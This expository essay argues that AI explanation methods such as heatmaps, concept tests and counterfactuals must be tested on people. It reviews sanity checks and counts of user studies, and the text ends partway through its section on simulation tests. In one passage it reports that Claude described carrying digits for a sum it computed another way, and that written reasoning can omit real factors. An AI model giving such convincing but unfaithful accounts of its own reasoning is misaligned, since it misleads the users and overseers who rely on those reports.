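# Testing Whether AI Explanations Help People, and Why Progress Cannot Be Judged Without It

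## What is an explanation of an AI model, and whom is it for?

An explanation of an AI model is information meant to help a person understand how the model works or why it produced a particular output. Explanation methods produce this information, and the field that studies them is called explainable AI or interpretability. The field exists because a modern AI model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by people, and even its developers often cannot tell why it gave one answer rather than another.

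In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out that AI systems contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and recommended jail sentences. They define an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition deliberately sets no standard of quality, so an explanation can be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. Showing that an explanation helps anyone therefore requires separate evidence.

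### What there is to explain

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, usually by giving each category a probability.

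Most of these models are neural networks, which compute in layers of small elements called units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, combines the results and passes on a single number. This number, called the unit's activation, is the strength of its response to the current input. In an image network, one unit might respond strongly to vertical edges and another to fur.

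Nobody decides what any single weight should stand for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher", in which each neuron connects to thousands of others. Suppose someone looks up one weight and finds 0.37. Its effect on the output depends on how active the units around it are, which depends on the input and on thousands of other weights. Looking up more weights does not help much when there are billions.

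In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was simple (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and took as input the activations of an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Because the true rule is plain here, which is rare, researchers can check whether an explanation of the classifier would let a reader work out the rule.

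### Six kinds of explanation

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts explanations of language models by the question each one answers. The same sorting works for images.

A heatmap answers the question of which parts of this input mattered most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a picture of a cat with the ears lit up, from which a viewer concludes that the ears settled the matter. There are many ways to compute one. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME, goes like this:

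1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum g, which sees only the list z′ of patches still visible, so that it imitates those outputs. The fit makes Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible, where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.
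4. Limit g to a handful of patches, and show the ones with the largest positive weights.

When the classifier labelled a husky in snow as "wolf", the patches that remained were snow. A reader who sees this should be able to predict how the classifier will label the next husky in snow.

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not what about that part mattered. The bright patch under the dog's paws might matter because it is white, grainy or at the bottom of the image. A concept-based explanation names what mattered, such as snow. To test for snow with the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst collects photographs of snow and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and finds the direction in activation space that separates them. The analyst can then measure how much the "wolf" output rises when the activations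 shift in that direction. The reader should learn that snow counts towards "wolf" in general, not just in one picture.

This problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applied a related method to a classifier that tells Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, and found concepts that included grass and the tops of human heads. Pasting a person into the corner of sixty photographs lowered the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score. Pasting in a blank patch instead changed the husky score little.

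A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that changes the output. For example, a mislabelled image of a husky in snow might be labelled "husky" once the snow is replaced with grass. The explanation should enable the reader to say what would have to change to get a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions about people, to help them understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time.

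Two further kinds explain a unit inside the network instead of an output. The simpler kind shows the photographs from a collection that activate the unit most. Say the unit pushes the classifier towards "wolf", and the top photographs all show wolves in snow. The unit could be responding to the wolves or to the snow, and the photographs cannot show which, an ambiguity that the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes. The other kind, feature visualization, generates an image. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image along the way to keep it from turning into static. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents this as a way to find out what part of a network responds to. Ideally, the image for a snow unit would be a pale, grainy texture with no animal in it. Either kind of explanation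 should let the reader tell which of two new photographs will activate the unit more.

Only language models can give the last kind of explanation, self-explanation. The snow classifier outputs only a probability. Suppose a language model that accepts images labels the same husky "wolf" and, when asked to explain, writes that the animal has long legs and a narrow muzzle. From that explanation, a reader should be able to predict the label for a long-legged husky on grass. If the snow determined the label, the prediction will probably fail, however sensible the explanation sounded. Madsen and colleagues see a general trade-off in which more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely. Explanations in ordinary language are among the more abstract.

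Ribeiro and colleagues did try their heatmaps on people: 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with heatmaps. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. That is encouraging, but no comparison group took a second look without heatmaps, and 12 students had already thought of snow unaided. Some of the gain may have come from being asked twice. (A later experiment with wolf and husky photographs had people predict the classifier's output, which is a harder test.)

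### Who needs an explanation

A developer wants to find the fault and fix it. If an explanation shows that the model relies on snow to identify wolves, the developer knows to collect photos of wolves on grass and retrain it. An auditor or regulator has to establish whether a model meets some requirement across many cases, and needs records that will withstand a challenge. A professional user, such as a ranger with a wolf-detecting camera, must decide now whether to act on a single output. A person affected by that output, such as the owner of a husky that the camera has misidentified as a wolf, wants to know what went wrong and how to dispute it.

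Published lists of audiences mostly resemble these four. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives a similar set from legal requirements, and its professional user is the human operator who monitors a system and can stop it, or who must approve every output. An explanation that suits one audience can be useless to another. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) assigns internal activations and word-by-word heatmaps to developers, log trails and counterfactuals to auditors, and simple, culturally accessible accounts to end users such as patients. In weather and climate work, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) expresses doubt that affected communities will engage with heatmaps at all. Needs also differ within a group. A farmer deciding when to plant may want one forecast explained, while a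 ministry setting water policy may want to know how the model behaves overall.

The people who design explanations are mostly not the people who need them. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) observed that developers, theorists and ethicists wrote the great majority of the literature, and that users generally did not contribute. If a developer finds a heatmap illuminating, that doesn't show that it will help users.

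European courts and lawmakers have started to spell out what an explanation must do for affected people. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too weak. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF notes that a detailed description of every step in the process does not satisfy the court either. Telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result may be appropriate, and that is close to a counterfactual explanation. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, includes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain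 decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables people to challenge the decision effectively.

### Faithful, convincing, helpful

People praise explanations for three properties that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output. It is convincing, or often "plausible" in the literature, if people find it believable. It is helpful if it improves what its intended reader can do, compared with having no explanation. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations from convincing ones and complained that many researchers do not make clear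 which they are evaluating.

The full list of a model's parameters is a perfectly faithful explanation, since the parameters and the network's layout together are the model. Madsen and colleagues mention "simply print all weights" as arguably the least abstract explanation possible, but nobody would find it convincing or be able to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about much smaller cases. When hundreds or thousands of features contribute to an output, no reader can be expected to understand why the model produced it, even if they can see every weight.

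An explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Readers will believe this because they would have done the sum that way, but anyone who used the explanation to predict Claude's arithmetic errors would look for slips in carrying, even though Claude did not add by carrying. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, and they suggest this may be the worst case of all. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning a language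 model writes out before its answer can also read like a logical derivation and still leave out factors that affected the result.

Helpfulness without the other two sounds impossible, but Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example. Picture a heatmap over a text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Yet users would do better with them than without, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked reasonable and distrust it when they did not. Jacovi and Goldberg put the gain down to the heatmap being more convincing when the model is right. It need not convince anybody, though. A user who knew that the highlights were rubbish could still read the punctuation as a warning light. (Such a system would have to detect the model's errors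 first, which is why the example is fictional.)

The example also shows that whether an explanation is helpful depends on the task. The punctuation heatmap helps people catch errors, but it doesn't help them predict what the model would do if a word in the text changed. To predict that, they need to know something true about the model. This is probably why faithfulness and helpfulness go together often enough for people to confuse them. It also supports the view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that the reader of an explanation wants to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct.

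An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help its reader, and faithfulness is itself hard to establish. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only assess it through indirect measures, whose results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judges cannot solve this problem, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because users perform better with it. A good faithfulness score, in turn, does not show that users perform better. Testing that requires giving people a task, such as predicting the model's output on inputs they have not seen (a simulation test), and comparing those who had the explanation with those who did not.

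## Why does judging a method's progress require testing it on people?

Researchers can develop explanation methods for years without testing them on other people. They can look at a new method's output, find it clearer than the old one's, perhaps compute a score, and publish. Leavitt and Morcos, of Facebook AI Research, argued in 2020 that habits like these had already caused "illusory progress" in parts of the field. They mainly object to researchers trusting their intuitions about a network without checking them, and discuss the lack of human testing in only a few short paragraphs. But the case for testing people comes from that broader objection and is hard to judge without it.

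### Unchecked intuitions

Leavitt and Morcos open with an example from statistics. Most values from a bell curve lie close to its centre, but in a bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly every point lies about 32 units from the centre (the square root of 1,000). The points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble, though people naturally expect them to cluster near the centre as they do in one dimension. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations at once, so anyone who pictures its behaviour in two or three dimensions can make a similar mistake.

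They list five impediments to good research on explanations. The main one is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims specific enough that some possible result would prove them wrong. Another is the allure of visualization, because a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network whether or not it represents the network accurately. Researchers also tend not to verify the assumptions behind their methods, such as the assumption that some property of a single unit matters to what the network does. They often don't quantify their findings, and someone who inspects a handful of images by eye can unintentionally pick the ones that fit. Finally, many studies of methods designed for people include no controlled experiment with people.

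Two case studies show the damage. One is about heatmaps. A heatmap should meet some simple conditions. If two images differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, the heatmap should mark that feature. It should not mark features that the network ignores. Two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same heatmaps, even if their parameters differ. Leavitt and Morcos cite studies in which many popular methods failed these conditions. They also cite two experiments in which heatmaps helped people predict a model's outputs only weakly or not at all.

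The other case study is about single units. Researchers often show the image that activates a unit most as a summary of what the unit does, but this summary can be badly wrong. For example, if a unit responds to random static, its feature visualization may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static images that activate the unit in practice.

Researchers have also relied heavily on class selectivity, which is how much a unit's response differs between categories. A unit that responds to cats and hardly to anything else is easy to describe, but it may not be important to the network. Researchers can test this by switching the unit off and measuring how much worse the network performs. In one well-known case, a unit in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, yet switching it off barely affected the network's ability to label sentiment. Other such experiments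 gave mixed results, and in some of them the selective units did matter more than the rest.

Switching a unit off is a limited test because the network learned its other parameters with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity from the start. The networks mostly performed well without selectivity, and some became more accurate. A researcher who spent years cataloguing selective units might therefore have learned very little about how the networks worked.

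### From a vague claim to one that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos show what a good hypothesis looks like by fixing a bad one about units that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

1. Very weak: selective units are the foundation of how neural networks function. No experiment could contradict this, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
2. Weak: if selectivity is important, networks should contain selective units. This could fail, but finding some such units would mean little. A few might turn up by chance, and the network might not use them.
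3. Average: if a network needs selective units to reach its best accuracy, switching them off should lower its accuracy. Now there is an experiment that tests cause and effect.
4. Strong: switching off curve units should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective units. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern across many units, removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single units.

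The last version is much better because it compares two explanations and specifies which result would favour each. The same repair works on claims about AI explanations. "This heatmap makes the classifier understandable" is about as vague as "foundation". A more precise claim is that people who study ten photographs with heatmaps will predict the classifier's labels on new photographs more accurately than people who study the same ten without heatmaps. An experiment could show that claim to be false. A still stronger version adds a third group, who get a drawing of the edges in each photograph and are told it is a heatmap. If they improve just as much, the improvement didn't come from information about the model.

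Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to state hypotheses that could fail, compare their examples with a baseline, and quantify what they can. They also want researchers to be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels. If a method is meant to inform people, they want researchers to "verify that it does so".

### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. A heatmap that would look the same for an untrained network can't help anyone find a fault in a trained one.

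Most of the methods they tested start from the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a toy model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is simply (w₁, w₂). Replace the weights with other numbers and the explanation changes with them, as it should. For a real image network, the test goes like this:

1. Take a trained network and compute a heatmap for a photograph.
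2. Replace the parameters in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Work down towards the input, randomizing more of the network each time, until nothing it learned is left. For the Inception v3 network this took 17 stages.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the heatmap is to the original. One measure ranks the pixels by importance in both heatmaps and correlates the two rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

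When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network, the plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which produces coarser heatmaps from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp, attractive pictures by discarding negative values as it computes the gradient back through the network. Those pictures stayed the same however much of the network they randomized, and so did those of a hybrid method, Guided GradCAM.

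Two more methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave confusing results. Both multiply the pixel values by something derived from the gradient. After several stages of randomization, their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the label now often counted against it. The correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost at once. The heatmaps still looked intact even though they no longer explained what the network was doing.

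The multiplication explains much of this. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are all zero. Multiplying every pixel by a random number leaves the background at zero but not the digit, so the result has the digit's shape regardless of what the network has learned.

A second test randomizes the data instead of the parameters. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images. Because there was no relation between images and labels to learn, an explanation of that relation should look very different for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that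 stays the same under random diagnoses did not explain the real ones either.

They also ran the photographs through an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output looked remarkably like some of the heatmaps. People also tend to notice edges, so a map of the edges in a cat photograph will highlight the ears and whiskers and seem sensible. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that such methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true.

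The experiment had no participants. Adebayo and colleagues judged for themselves that the bad heatmaps looked plausible. The experiment shows that looks are a poor guide to faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether any of the heatmaps, including the ones that passed, help people.

Passing the test is also less impressive than it sounds, because a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent result, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common similarity measure contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the heatmaps count as thoroughly different, which is what a method needs to pass.

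Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so the lake should be unmarked in both cases.

Binder and colleagues developed both arguments to explain a conflict between the randomization test and a different measure of faithfulness. For that measure, they replaced image patches with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how well the heatmap's scores matched the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, did clearly better on this measure than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Two reasonable-sounding computed tests thus ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders, and neither result shows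 which heatmap a person could use.

Researchers have since applied the randomization test to language models. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model can write a description of each feature, and a program can score how well the description fits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained language models and for ones with random parameters, and found them similar in many settings. *SAEBench* (2025) found a larger difference. Autoencoders for a trained model clearly beat those for a random one on most measures that use labelled data, but only slightly on the automated description score, and the random model did better on one measure. These results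 suggest that a high description score alone is weak evidence that anyone has learned something about the model.

### The argument about progress

Leavitt and Morcos never set out their reasoning about progress as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of an explanation method is to improve what some group of people can do, such as predict a model's outputs or find its faults.
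2. A newer method is progress over an older one only if it serves that purpose better.
3. An explanation can look better, or get a better computed score, without people doing any better with it.
4. Nobody has shown that the particular score in use goes up and down with people's performance.
5. Therefore, a field that relies on looks and scores cannot tell whether its newer methods are progress.

The second premise is hard to deny if you accept the first. Adebayo and colleagues support the third premise for judgments based on how explanations look. For judgments based on scores, the disagreement between measures that Binder and colleagues found is enough to cause worry, because two measures that rank the same methods in opposite orders can't both track how well people do.

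The fourth premise carries most of the weight, and it is one that experiments could overturn. If someone showed that a score reliably predicts people's performance on a task, researchers could use the score for that task and run far fewer human tests. They would still need people to establish the link. According to Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, most such measures came about without much consideration for the end user. (Researchers have since compared some of them with people's performance, and found gaps.)

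The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem. It doesn't follow that the newer methods are bad, only that nobody knows.

Suppose a research group works on the classifier that uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, and publishes three heatmap methods in three years. As a proxy measure, the group greys out the patches that a heatmap marks and records how far the probability of the classifier's chosen label falls. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the score is 0.60. Another team runs a simulation test on the same three methods. Its participants study ten photographs with heatmaps and then predict the classifier's labels on new photographs.

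| Method | Proxy score | People's prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 70% |
| Second | 0.70 | 72% |
| Third | 0.80 | 69% |

Someone who sees only the proxy scores will conclude that the field is advancing steadily. They will try to find out why the third method scored higher and do more of the same, perhaps outlining the important pixels even more tightly to reach 0.90. A company that wants to explain its own classifier will choose the third method.

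The other column, however, shows no improvement from the second or third method. With 50 participants per method and 20 predictions each, differences of up to about four points could easily be chance. The next step is to find out why readers didn't improve. Maybe the first heatmap already made it clear that snow was important, and a neater outline of the same snow told them nothing new. If so, a different kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual, is worth building. Or maybe readers saw the bright patch under the animal and thought the paws were important, in which case the next method should name the snow. In both cases, it would be a mistake to spend a year on a fourth heatmap method that scores 0.90.

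The human results also lack a baseline for how well people do with the photographs and labels alone. If people get 70% that way, none of the three methods helps. If they get 55%, the first method helped and the next two added no further improvement. The proxy scores would be the same in both cases.

If accuracy had risen from 70% to 76% to 83%, that would have been some reason to trust the proxy, at least for similar heatmaps and the same task.

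Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, think it unlikely that explanation methods can advance by trial and error, with theory trailing behind, as machine learning did. People who tinkered with neural networks could see predictive accuracy go up, but in explainability, they write, "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress". Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, makes the comparison with ImageNet, a photo-labelling challenge whose results everyone in computer vision accepted as a measure of progress. The comparison is a good one because ImageNet tested models on the task they were meant to do, whereas lowering a probability by greying out patches of an image isn't what a heatmap is for.

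### Objections

Some research on the inside of models isn't meant to inform a reader, so the first premise doesn't apply to it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up the demand for falsifiable claims, but for other uses: repairing a model, detecting a faulty mechanism behind a correct-looking answer, and predicting failures before they happen. Researchers can find out whether such work succeeds or fails without a panel of readers. One project the paper describes strengthened a language model's internal features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text), which improved the model's performance on problems that required them. In another, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

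This objection is correct, and the people calling for human tests mostly grant it. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research whose main goal is to understand neural networks scientifically. Leavitt and Morcos likewise limit their advice to methods meant to inform a human. Their own experiments on selectivity tested networks rather than people, which was the right choice for their question.

But the exemption depends on what a paper claims. If a paper claims that a method makes medical AI understandable to doctors, the exemption no longer applies, however deep inside the network the method goes. One borderline case is a developer who repairs a model by reading descriptions of its features and choosing one to adjust. The developer is then a reader, so it would be worth checking whether developers choose better with the descriptions than without them.

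A more worrying objection is that people like false explanations, so they shouldn't decide which methods are best. Adebayo and colleagues found that useless heatmaps looked plausible, and a field that optimized for approval could end up with explanations that are increasingly pleasing but false. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation. If so, a satisfaction survey can make nearly every new method look like a success.

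I think this objection defeats human tests that ask people for their opinion, but it is much weaker against tests of performance. Suppose an edge map convinces a participant that the classifier looks at a wolf's ears. The participant may rate the map highly, but will then predict "wolf" for a wolf on grass and find that the classifier calls it a husky. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that a study should measure whether people do a task better, not whether they find the explanation plausible or satisfying.

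Performance tests don't catch everything either. An explanation can help with the cases in the test and mislead people about others, and it can help without being faithful, as with the heatmap that highlighted punctuation whenever the model was wrong. That is a reason to keep testing faithfulness as well. Leavitt and Morcos call rigorous controls and human verification "two sides of the same coin", and they don't argue for giving up the controls. Computed checks don't need participants, so it makes sense to run them first and save participants' time for the methods that pass. Binder and colleagues would add that a method should not be rejected for failing a single check.

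Human tests are also slow and expensive, and the participants may be biased or unlike the eventual users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reply that machine learning researchers already use datasets with the same problems. ImageNet and collections of film reviews took a long time to assemble, contain human biases, and may not match the conditions in which a model will be used. Suh and colleagues also compare human tests to clinical trials, which a drug company has to run even if it has good biological reasons to expect its drug to work.

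Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise for researchers who can't run a human study every time. Researchers would treat a property such as stability as a hypothesis about what helps people with a particular task, and test that hypothesis on people before using the property as a score. They would need fewer human studies, but would still need some. They would also have to name the task. Many papers on explainable AI, and perhaps most, don't clearly distinguish which task the explanation is for, according to *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*

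### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian for three months to find out how many explainable AI papers test their methods on people. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI, of which only 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people then read each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people in some way. That is 0.7% of the whole collection. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the study, Suh recalls expecting 40%, or maybe 30% when feeling pessimistic.

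Of the 109 papers that failed, some described their method as explainable by design and therefore not in need of a test. Others used data from people to train a model, or compared its output with human labels, but never showed anyone an explanation.

I wouldn't take the 0.7% literally. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that mention a user study only in the body. It also left out workshop papers, and the 18,254 include some scientific work that doesn't need a human test. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but note that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%.

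Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from the three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. An earlier survey of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five had tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotes.

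The figures differ mostly because of where and how people looked for user studies. These studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. Even by the highest figure, four in five papers included no test on users.

Practitioners don't seem to make up for the lack of user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Four had conducted a user study. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number said explanations had helped them significantly. Those who reported being helped may well be right, but most of them had no way to show it, and people who found explanations useful were probably more likely to answer the survey.

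Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that contain user studies, so Suh and colleagues probably missed many. Most of the studies were not reproducible and did not discuss their limitations. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with a placebo explanation, such as an edge drawing that participants believe to be a heatmap. The participants and settings tended to be quite unlike real users and applications. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field, also found that many user studies lacked rigour and called for standard reporting guidelines.

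Suh and colleagues found the same problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, several relied on two or three experts, and many used college students to test tools for doctors or pilots. Many evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Nearly any method could win that kind of comparison, and people might still have done just as well without its explanations.

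## How can one measure whether an explanation produced understanding?

A useful test gives people a task they can't do well without knowing something about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use, and researchers still work with those levels.

### Three levels of evaluation

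In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real work. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanation while researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the explanation with one a person wrote for the same purpose. A good result is strong evidence that the explanation helps, because the experiment tests it on the task it was made for. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have been unclear, the doctors may have ignored it, or the model may have had no information that they lacked. These studies also take a lot of time, and Madsen and colleagues note that researchers who study language models rarely run them.

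A human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people but gives them a simplified task. For example, untrained volunteers might predict how a classifier will label photographs. Volunteers are cheaper than doctors and easier to find, and the researcher can vary one thing at a time, such as how long they have to read the explanation. But the simplified task may leave out something important. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and warned that even slight differences between the simplified task and the real one may stop the results from carrying over.

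A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score, such as the number of rules in an explanation, or how far a probability falls when the marked patches of a photograph are greyed out. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such scores suit kinds of explanation that have already done well in tests with people, methods that aren't mature yet, and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. So each easier level of evaluation depends on a more demanding one to show that it measures the right thing.

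Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". A team that has only computed a score can claim only that the score improved. To claim that its method helps doctors, it must test the method with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

### Simulation, fault-finding and ratings

In a forward simulation test, people predict what the model will output for an input. For example, they might predict how the classifier that uses snow to tell wolves from huskies will label a husky on grass. In a counterfactual simulation test, people see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version. They might see that the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", then predict its label after someone paints out the snow. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people say what change would produce a different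 output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, switched to predictions because they are easier to collect in large numbers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" in Hase and Bansal's sense.

Someone who does well on a simulation test can anticipate the model on inputs like those in the test. They may still not know when to overrule it or how to repair it. Doing badly isn't conclusive either, because some models are too complicated for anyone to simulate. Rong and colleagues list easier tasks for such models, such as saying which features the model uses, or which of several inputs will get the highest score. (For a unit inside a network, people can choose which of two images will activate it more.)

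In a fault-finding task, participants look for something wrong with the model, such as a bias or a feature it shouldn't be using. This is close to what developers and auditors need. The results that Rong and colleagues collected vary widely. In one study, participants found about half of the faults. In another, they detected a bias 88.9% of the time but described it correctly only 66.7% of the time, so some knew that something was wrong without knowing what. Success at finding one kind of fault is weak evidence about finding other kinds. The task also needs some models without faults, because otherwise a participant who reports a fault every time would get a perfect score.

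The easiest method is to have participants rate how far they agree with statements like "I understand how the AI works". This measures how well people feel they understand, which is useful for predicting whether they will bother to read the explanations. But Rong and colleagues report that people's sense of how well they understand often doesn't match their test results, and that people tend to rate their understanding lower after they have had to apply it.

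### Errors that spoil a simulation test

**The explanation gives away the answer.** In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test, people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. LIME's explanations can include the model's predicted probability, so a participant could read the output off the explanation. LIME would score nearly perfectly even if its weights were nonsense. Colin and colleagues make the same objection to any test that leaves such explanations on screen.

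The usual control is to explain one set of examples and test people on a different set without explanations. A counterfactual test can keep the explanation visible, because the explanation is for the original input and the question is about an altered one. However, if most alterations leave the output unchanged, people can do well by always answering "same", so half of the alterations should change the output.

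Another option is to use an explanation that doesn't reveal the AI's answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. The explanation was a heatmap that marked this stretch but looked the same for both classes, so people still had to study the curve and work out the rule.

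Explanations in words are harder to control because they often state the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. To correct for this, it separates the explanations that leak from those that don't, computes the gain in accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 2. The plain average is about 27 points, but the adjusted average is 16.

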